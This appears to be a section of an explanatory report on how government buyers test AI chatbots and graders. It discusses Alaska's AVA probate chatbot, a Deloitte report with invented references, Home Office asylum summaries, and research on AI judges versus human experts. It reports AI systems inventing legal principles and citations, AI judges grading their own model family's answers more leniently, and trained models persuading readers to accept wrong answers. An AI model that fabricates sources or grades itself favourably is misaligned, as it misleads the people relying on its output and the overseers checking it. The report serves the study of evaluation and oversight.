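Other buyers could copy some good features of the long list. Many questions sound like something a bereaved relative would type, including one about a father whose family "never did went through the probate process". Others concern local matters that a general-purpose model might get wrong, such as fishing permits and shares in Alaska Native corporations. One question asks how to sell a dead mother's house and another asks the same about a dead father's, so the pair works as a simple metamorphic test. The list also includes "Can you represent me?" and "My husband hits me", which test whether a probate chatbot recognises that someone needs a different kind of help.

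The short list covers the basic steps of a probate case but leaves out fishing permits, requests for representation and domestic violence. One of its 16 questions asks which bills to pay first and another asks which creditors to pay first, so the two test much the same knowledge.

The attorneys were probably most useful in the first round. Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice*, a summary of a webinar about AVA and a Canadian chatbot, reports that AVA hallucinated in the initial test, inferring incorrect legal principles. A webmaster would probably have taken these for real rules. It is not clear whether the attorneys judged every answer or shared the grading with colleagues. Court Leader's lists contain no model answers, so a colleague without legal training would have needed to compare each reply with the court's web pages.

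The team responded to the hallucinations by vetting all the material that AVA relies on. Cyberjustice Laboratory concludes that AVA therefore provides only legally reliable responses. But the Alaska Court System warns in its list of frequently asked questions, *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*, that AVA may make mistakes, and tells users to check each answer against the linked pages.

The team had completed its first test by April 2025, and the court released AVA in January 2026. Court Leader's Advantage describes a launch with mounting delays and expectations that didn't match reality. A buyer who keeps finding errors ought to wait, so a delay of at least nine months is not necessarily a bad sign. But none of these accounts gives the score from any round, so an outsider can't tell how much the answers improved or what score the court considered good enough.

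### What a perfect score on 16 questions proves

Suppose AVA answered all 16 questions on the short list correctly and the attorneys graded its answers without a mistake. The table shows how often chatbots of different quality would get all 16 right if the questions were a random sample of what people ask.

| True accuracy | Chance of a perfect score on 16 questions | Chance of a perfect score on 89 questions |
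|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 19% | under 0.1% |
| 95% | 44% | 1% |
| 99% | 85% | 41% |

A perfect score on 16 questions rules out a very bad chatbot, but at 95% confidence the chatbot could still answer up to 17% of all questions wrong. That limit would be 18% with 15 questions and about 3% with 89. A lenient grader weakens the short test further. If the grader overlooked half of all errors, a chatbot with 90% accuracy would get a perfect score on the 16 questions 44% of the time.

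These figures are too generous, because LawDroid had been working on the questions. Five of the 16 appear word for word on the long list, and most of the others are close variants. The company had refined AVA's responses over several rounds, using the team's grades. A vendor can fix every failed answer on a list without improving the answers to other questions.

The short list is better suited to the job the court gave it, rechecking AVA as the system changed. If AVA had answered all 16 questions correctly before an update and got one wrong afterwards, the team would know that something had broken. But an update that spoiled 5% of all answers would have only about a 56% chance of affecting at least one of the 16.

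The court could have withheld 40 questions from the vendor at the start and used only the rest for refinement. A perfect score on those 40 would have limited the plausible error rate to about 7%, and grading them would have taken an attorney less than seven hours at ten minutes per answer. The court now has better evidence in its transcripts of people's questions and AVA's replies. It says it may work with outside organisations to audit the answers and publish a report. A random sample of transcripts would show how AVA handles real questions, including ones nobody on the team thought of.

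Beagle+, the Canadian chatbot from the same webinar, shows both the value of legal graders and the problem with scores from repeated testing. It belongs to the People's Law School, a non-profit in British Columbia, so it is not a government purchase. Cyberjustice Laboratory reports that accuracy was 70% in early trials with GPT-3.5, 90% with GPT-4, and 99% after the developers refined the system with legal oversight. Thomson Reuters also credits repeated testing and refinement for the 99%. Neither account gives the number of questions. If the chatbot answered 99 out of 100 correctly, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 95% to nearly 100%, and lower on new questions if the developers had tuned it on the same 100.

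One of Beagle+'s early mistakes was to reinforce a common misconception in British Columbia that private car sales are always final. Many lay graders would presumably have passed the answer because they believed it too.

### A government report with invented references

In a 2025 Australian case, the buyer was accepting a document rather than an AI system. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had paid the consultancy Deloitte to review the computer system behind automated penalties for welfare recipients, under a contract worth about A$440,000. The department accepted the report and published it in July. The Associated Press reported in October that it contained references to academic works that do not exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that it had used a generative AI system.

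Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors. One of the first was a book he had never heard of, attributed to a colleague but outside her field. A domain expert can spot this kind of error without being asked to look for it. But as with the legal tools' invented citations, the department did not need an expert to find these errors. A junior official could have looked up the book and searched the judgment for the quotation.

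Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee, and the department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. The refund is consistent with laboratory evidence from Dulleck and colleagues that liability can discipline sellers, but it happened only because an outsider, Rudge, noticed the fault after publication. Rudge would never have seen the report if the department had kept it private, as organisations often do with consultants' work, and outsiders never see most acceptance tests either.

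### The Home Office's asylum summaries

In 2025, the UK Home Office published an evaluation of its own pilot of a tool that summarises asylum interview transcripts for the officials who decide asylum claims. The tool saved an average of 23 minutes per case. The Home Office found that 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and removed them from the pilot.

Publishing the 9% figure was useful because it gives other buyers an error rate from the department that wanted to use the tool. The figure includes missing references, which do less harm than a wrong account of why someone fled. It also counts only the faults the checkers found. If they missed one faulty summary in three, the true share of faulty summaries would be 13.5%, and about 5% of those left in the pilot would have been faulty.

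Removing the bad summaries protected asylum seekers, but it meant that the officials in the pilot saw better summaries, on average, than the tool had produced. Their opinions and the 23 minutes saved would apply to everyday use only if the Home Office kept checking every summary first, and the checking time would reduce the saving. A department that screens outputs before a trial should therefore report separate results for the full set, and how long the screening took.

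### What official rules require of graders

The main US rule is memorandum M-25-22, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. According to GAO, OMB encourages agencies to test proposed AI systems before awarding a contract and to keep evaluating them afterwards. For independent evaluations, it tells agencies to use data that they have defined, that the vendor cannot access, and that resemble the data the system will meet in use. The memorandum does not apply to Alaska's courts or Ontario's purchasing agency, but both would have had trouble meeting the condition on vendor access, because LawDroid worked from the court's test results and Ontario sent its recordings to the vendors.

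The OMB is less specific about who should be involved. It tells agencies to assemble a team with expertise in relevant areas, including purchasing, information technology, cybersecurity, privacy, civil rights, budgeting, data, law and programme evaluation, and "other areas as necessary". That phrase allows an agency to include a physician when the system writes medical notes, or a claims specialist when it assesses benefits, but does not require it to. A team could cover every field the OMB names and still have nobody who could tell whether an answer about a veteran's medical condition was right.

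Agencies had until 29 December 2025 to align their policies with the memorandum. GAO found that none of the four agencies with purchases in its review required staff to record lessons from AI purchases, although OMB wants agencies to share such lessons through a common repository. All four agreed to change this, and Homeland Security planned to do so by July 2026. Records of the graders' qualifications and the errors they found could help the next agency considering the same product build on earlier tests. GAO's recommendation mentions best practices on contract clauses but not these details.

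NHS England's guidance on AI scribes, also from April 2025, goes further in requiring a domain expert. It refers hospitals and other providers to an existing safety standard, DCB0160, which requires any organisation introducing a health IT system to have a clinical safety officer. The officer must be a registered clinician and oversees the assessment of the system's risks to patients. A parallel standard requires the supplier to have one too. Under the NHS rules, a clinician must take responsibility before a scribe goes into use, whereas a US agency buying the same product could comply with M-25-22 by consulting its lawyers and engineers.

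A clinical safety officer can take responsibility for a risk assessment without comparing any notes with recordings. The officer can identify "the scribe records the wrong drug" as a hazard and list the doctor's review as the safeguard. The guidance also expects clinicians to check the notes, but that check can depend heavily on the individual, as the physicians at Davis showed when they graded drafts from memory. The officer's staff could compare a random sample of approved notes with the recordings.

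## Answer keys, rubrics and AI judges as substitutes for an expert

Few buyers can afford to have a physician or lawyer grade every answer in every test. The imaginary city could instead pay its housing lawyer to spend a few days writing down what good answers contain, and leave the grading to clerks or an AI judge. How well this works depends on whether the grader can tell if an answer is right from the written material alone, without knowledge that only the lawyer has.

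### Answer keys

With a good answer key, the clerk only has to judge whether the chatbot's reply means the same as "30 days", and doesn't need to know how long a landlord may hold a deposit. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests language models on questions about statutes, two authors graded answers with the official answer and the relevant legal documents in front of them. They say this made reliable grading feasible without specialised legal expertise. Their chance-corrected agreement (kappa) was 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the graders with legal expertise in Magesh and colleagues' study. Kappa measures how consistently they graded, not how many errors a lawyer would have found in the answers they both passed.

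An AI judge graded the same kind of answers, all of them written by GPT-4o:

| | People marked it right | People marked it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge passed it | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| AI judge failed it | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge passed only 3% of the wrong answers but failed 15% of the right ones, sometimes because they weren't specific enough. It would have given GPT-4o 62%, while the human graders gave it 72%. If the city used a judge like this and kept its 90% threshold, it would reject nearly every vendor, since even a flawless chatbot would average 85%.

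The lawyer could correct most of the judge's mistakes by re-grading only the answers it failed. This is normally a bad idea because the wrong answers a grader misses are among the passes, but this judge passed very few wrong answers. The city would first have to confirm that the judge's miss rate was as low on the city's own questions.

Answer keys work best when the answers are short. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compared an AI judge with a human annotator on factual questions with one or several correct answers. They agreed on 98% to 100% of the grades. For *Climate Finance Bench* (2025), people graded 330 longer answers as correct, incomplete or incorrect, and AI judges did the same, given the right answers. The best judge agreed with the people on 68.7% of the answers under a strict measure and 83.9% under a looser one that also accepted "incomplete". The city could make grading easier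 by asking only about deadlines and fees, but the test would leave out the complicated disputes in which tenants most need good advice.

An AI judge may also disregard the answer key. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) investigates cases in which a judge's own knowledge interferes with its use of the reference answer. The risk is especially high for a city whose rule differs from the usual one. If most cities give landlords 60 days and this one gives them 30, the judge might pass an answer of 60 days. The city can check for this by giving the judge some deliberately false keys and seeing whether it still grades by them.

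### What a rubric leaves out

OpenAI's HealthBench, a 2025 test of how well language models handle conversations about health, uses rubrics on a large scale. Physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation, with points for what a good reply should contain and deductions for what it should avoid. An AI judge decides which criteria a reply meets, so the test can then grade any number of models without further work from the physicians.

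A rubric mostly catches the errors its author expected. Suppose the housing lawyer's rubric gives points for mentioning the 30-day deadline, a written demand and the mediation office, and deducts them for telling the tenant to stop paying rent. A chatbot's answer could get full marks even if it also said, wrongly, that a tenant without a signed inventory has no claim. The lawyer could add a final criterion, "contains no false statement", but a clerk who doesn't know the law can't apply it.

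*GPBam* (2026), a collection of German public law exam cases, has the same difficulty. Its AI judges compare each essay with a reference solution, but they may give credit for a different solution if it is legally sound. This is fair to good essays that take another approach, but it means the reference solution no longer determines the grade.

The lawyer can find some of the gaps by trying a draft of the rubric on real answers. Seeing real answers prompted the dietitians in the experiment described earlier to add criteria. Trying the draft on several vendors' chatbots would probably reveal more gaps than trying it on one, because the chatbots may make different mistakes.

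Experts disagree even when they share a rubric and a reference answer. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had five language models fill in the missing words in 3,800 medical flashcards. Ten physicians marked the answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to judge. On the 200 flashcards that all ten graded, pairs of physicians agreed 84% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.61. The rubric required an answer to be "sufficiently complete", but the physicians neither discussed what that meant nor practised grading together. A buyer could reduce such disagreements by having its graders mark 20 answers together first.

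### High agreement can hide a high miss rate

Most studies of AI judges report how often they agree with experts. If the system under test is good, this figure is a poor guide to how many errors the judge passes. Suppose three graders mark 1,000 chatbot answers, of which 950 are right and 50 are wrong.

| Grader | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Agreement with an expert | Kappa | Miss rate |
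|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 950 | 50 | 95% | 0 | 100% |
| Lenient | 940 | 30 | 96% | 0.48 | 60% |
| Strict | 855 | 5 | 90% | 0.43 | 10% |

The first grader agrees with the expert 95% of the time without reading any answers. Kappa shows that this agreement is no better than chance, but it ranks the lenient grader above the strict one because the strict grader's 95 false alarms outweigh the 25 extra errors it catches. A buyer who cares mainly about catching errors should ask for the miss rate, which is the share of wrong answers the grader accepts.

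The physicians' grades show the same effect in reverse, because most of the flashcard answers were wrong. Physicians agreed on 89% of the answers from the smallest Gemma model and 83% of those from a larger one, yet kappa was slightly lower for the small model (0.62 versus 0.66). About 14% of the small model's answers were correct, so two physicians who marked nearly every answer as wrong would have agreed most of the time anyway.

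Perfect agreement can also be weak evidence. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), an evaluation based on questions about the EU's AI Act, a human reviewer checked 50 of an AI judge's decisions and agreed with all of them. If five of those decisions had concerned wrong answers, the judge would have caught all five, but its true rate of missing wrong answers could still have been as high as 43% (the upper end of a 95% interval). To measure that rate, a buyer needs a sample with many wrong answers.

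### How AI judges compare with experts

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to choose the better of two AI answers to each of 25 questions in their field. GPT-4 and ten lay people per field judged the same pairs.

| Who agreed with whom | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
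| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| AI judge with experts | 64% | 60% |
| AI judge with lay people | 80% | 80% |

Guessing would have produced 50%. Telling the judge to act as an expert raised its agreement with the experts by four percentage points and lowered its agreement with the lay people by the same amount.

The explanations suggest why the judge agreed with the lay people. It tended to pick the more detailed answer, while the experts often wanted a short one that a patient could follow. It also missed harmful advice. One psychologist objected strongly to an answer that gave someone a probable diagnosis from a few vague symptoms.

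This pattern could easily mislead a buyer. If the city checked its AI judge against its own clerks, 80% agreement would look reassuring, but the judge and the clerks might be overlooking the same things. Szymanski and colleagues suspect the pattern comes from training, since developers usually adjust their models to the preferences of lay people. However, the experiment measured preferences between two answers, so it can't give a miss rate, and it used GPT-4, which is an old model.

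Without an answer key, an AI judge has to rely on its own knowledge. *No Free Labels* (2025) tested this on an existing set of questions with corrected answers and on 160 new business and finance questions for which experts wrote reference answers. Judges matched human grades much better on questions they could answer correctly. Giving them an expert's reference answer largely fixed the weaker agreement on the other questions.

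If the chatbot says that landlords have 60 days and the judge makes the same mistake, the judge will pass the error. Two models probably share errors most often on the questions where the chatbot most needs checking, such as those about obscure or recently amended rules. Newer judges get more facts right, but even the best model can't account for an amendment that the council passed last week unless somebody supplies the text. For such questions, an hour of the lawyer's work on the answer key will probably help more than a more expensive judge.

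Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, gave language models the same written guidelines that experts had used to label texts in finance, law and biomedicine. The models matched the experts' labels 63% to 69% of the time on average. In law, the best result was 86.5% on contracts but 47.5% on court decisions, so a buyer shouldn't assume that a judge that works well on one will work well on the other. Models that reason at length before answering did little better in most comparisons.

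Agreement among AI judges is poor evidence that they are right. When three models discussed their labels, their accuracy improved and they ended up agreeing almost completely, but they still got many labels wrong, including some that one of them had got right at the start. One model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rarely changed its labels even when the others had the correct one.

The benefit of pooling judges' grades without discussion varies across studies. *GPBam* cites research on German exam scripts in which pooling three models raised agreement with expert marks by up to 0.15 on a kappa-type scale over the best single model. With the medical flashcards, the best panel of five judges improved on the best single judge by 0.001. Averaging may help more with essays, which are marked on a scale, than with short answers that are either right or wrong.

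### The nine AI graders of medical answers

Nine newer AI models graded the same flashcard answers using the physicians' criteria. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' majority verdict on 87.8% of the answers. A single physician agreed with the majority of the other nine physicians on 88.3%. The weakest model, which is small enough to run on a laptop, agreed with the physicians' majority on 69.2%.

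A buyer with a good answer key and a good AI judge can therefore get close to one physician's grading on short medical questions. But the models that wrote the answers were only 18% to 66% accurate. A hospital would be testing a much better system, whose errors would be rarer and perhaps less obvious. Philipp and colleagues report agreement but not miss rates, so readers can't tell how many wrong answers the best judge passed.

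Five of the judges also graded their own answers, and four of them marked these correct more often than judges from other model families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. Five of six comparisons in which a judge graded a related model's answers showed the same tendency, with differences of 4 to 12 points. A bias of that size could easily lift a poor chatbot's score above the city's threshold. Some of the difference may be general leniency, though, because the comparison covers only how judges graded their own or related models' answers, and a judge that was lenient with every model would show the same pattern.

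Either way, the city should ask which model the chatbot runs on and choose a judge from another developer. If the vendor won't say, the city can have two unrelated judges grade the same answers and look at where the grades differ.

AI judges rarely abstain when a question is beyond their ability. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of the answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of those to the hardest. Seven of the nine AI judges abstained on about 0.5% or fewer overall, and two of the best never did. A city that sent its lawyer only the answers the judge abstained on might therefore send her nothing. A random sample of the answers the judge passed would be more useful.

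### Judgement without a key

Some questions have no agreed answer to put in an answer key. For example, the Polish exam for members of the chamber that hears public procurement appeals includes a written part that requires legal judgement. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), an AI judge's marks differed substantially from the examining committee's.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested much stronger models on a harder kind of judgement. Experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals, and the models had to predict which of two proposals the researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right on 60% of 92 pairs. The team estimated that another researcher would have matched these preferences on 77% of pairs. The margin of error for each model was about ten points, so even the best result was barely distinguishable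 from guessing. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, scored near chance.

These models do far better than their predecessors on many technical tasks, but they still did not reliably predict experts' preferences. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different questions. Pairs that addressed the same question were harder, and on these the models seemed to pay too much attention to how directly each proposal answered it.

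The researchers also agreed with each other barely more often than chance before any discussion, at an estimated 53%. After they discussed their differences with a partner, agreement was 68% for the judgements they felt strongly confident about. Keeping only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five raised it to 77%. Some of the disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal.

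A buyer can copy the discussion at little expense. Dropping the close cases is riskier in an acceptance test, because those answers are part of what the buyer is paying for. If the lawyers can't agree on whether an answer is acceptable, the buyer should report that answer separately instead of removing it from the total.

### Errors that a model finds and an expert misses

AI judges sometimes do better than an expert. The 2026 version of *FindTheFlaws* tested whether models and experts could tell if written solutions contained errors, and identify those errors. Several experts had validated the correct verdicts. The table gives the models' and experts' F1 scores for telling correct work from flawed work, and the share of flawed solutions or sentences in which they identified the right error. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false passes and false alarms.

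| Material | Experts' F1 | Best model's F1 | Experts identified the error | Best model identified the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam answers (one clinician) | 0.55 | 0.94 | 34% | 80% |
| Surgery, sentence by sentence (vote of three clinicians) | 0.94 | 0.94 | 85% | 82% |
| US law, sentence by sentence | 0.91 | 0.90 | 59% | 82% |

On the medical exam answers, OpenAI's o3 far outperformed the clinician. Its F1 score implies that it passed at most about eight of the 160 flawed answers, or 5%. Passing every answer would have produced an F1 of 0.44, not much below the clinician's 0.55.

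This comparison probably exaggerates the model's advantage. The exam covers many specialties, so a single clinician will often be working outside their own. The questions come from MedQA, so o3 may have seen them in training. However, the errors were real ones that a language model made, on questions chosen because it had answered them incorrectly. The best model did no better than a vote of three surgical clinicians. The legal results come from only 40 answers, so they are much less certain.

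Another AI model decided whether each description of an error matched the expert's, and it may have been biased toward descriptions written in a model's style. Even so, a buyer that can afford only one generalist physician should consider adding an AI judge to the physician's grading. Each may catch errors that the other misses, and the physician can settle any disagreements.

### Showing an AI's criticism to a human grader

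The city could have the AI judge write a criticism of each answer for the clerk instead of deciding itself. The clerk might not know that 60 days is wrong, but could look up the ordinance if the criticism pointed to the number.

The longer version of *FindTheFlaws* describes a 2022 experiment in which Saunders and colleagues showed people AI-written criticisms of summaries. The readers found about 50% more flaws than they did without help. With the same proportional improvement, the city's clerk would catch 75% of errors instead of 50%. The chatbot with 85% accuracy would then score about 87% on average instead of 91%, and the city would probably reject it. But a clerk who caught only 20% of errors without help would still miss 70% with it.

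These figures assume the criticism doesn't lead the clerk to mark more correct answers wrong. It might, because a model asked to find faults may invent some. Summaries are also an easy case, since a reader can compare each criticism with the original text. A clerk who reads that an answer "misapplies the exception for furnished flats" may have no way to check.

AI help can also mislead in the other direction. Wen and colleagues' readers accepted more wrong answers after training made the model better at defending them, and a criticism that finds nothing wrong could similarly persuade a clerk to stop looking. *FindTheFlaws* reviews several experiments in which two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, a setup meant to prevent this. Judges were right more often this way than when they heard a single model that might be arguing for the wrong side. Most of these studies used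 questions about a story that the judge could not read in full, so it is unclear how far the results apply to someone who lacks the training to follow the argument.

A criticism can also be right in its verdict but wrong in its reason. In one part of the 2026 experiment, models and programmers examined arguments that correctly classified a piece of code as right or wrong but misdescribed what was wrong with it. The best model explained the real problem in 40% of cases and the programmers in 26%. If the city sends such a criticism to the vendor as a list of repairs, the vendor could fix the wrong thing and leave the real error in place.

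The city could measure the benefit by giving half its clerks the answers with the criticisms and the other half the answers alone, then comparing how many known errors and how many right answers each group rejected.

### Planted errors

That experiment needs answers known to be wrong. The cheapest way to get them is to plant errors, as in the 50 altered answers suggested earlier. Once the lawyer has written these answers, the clerks can grade without an expert present, and the same set can test an AI judge.

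*GPBam* runs a simple check on its AI judges. For each exam case, it submits three answers whose quality is already known: the reference solution, the reference solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. A judge should give the first a very high mark and the other two very low ones. These controls expose a judge that gives high marks to fluent legal prose regardless of its content. They don't show whether a judge would detect one wrong deadline in an otherwise good answer, because they are much too easy.

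Editing can make planted errors easier to spot than real ones. Suppose the lawyer changes "30 days" to "60 days" but leaves a later sentence in which a tenant who left on 1 April is due the deposit on 1 May. A careful clerk can find the contradiction without knowing the ordinance. A chatbot that made the 60-day error itself would probably have calculated the date to match. The lawyer should therefore have a model rewrite the whole answer to fit the false rule, and then check the result.

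The city will overestimate the chatbot's accuracy if the planted errors are easier to catch than the real ones. Suppose the clerk passes 20% of the planted errors but 50% of the real ones, and the chatbot scores 90.8% as before. If the city uses the 20% rate to correct the score, it gets (0.908 − 0.20) / (0.98 − 0.20), or about 91%. The true accuracy is 85%, so the city would accept a chatbot it should have rejected, while believing it had corrected for the clerk's mistakes.

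Errors that AI systems have actually made are usually a better source than errors introduced deliberately. *FindTheFlaws* uses both and acknowledges that introducing flaws deliberately is somewhat artificial. The city could save the wrong answers its lawyer finds in early trials, including those from vendors it rejects, and use them to test its clerks later. The collection would contain only errors the lawyer had noticed, so the city still wouldn't know how often the clerks miss errors that fool her too.
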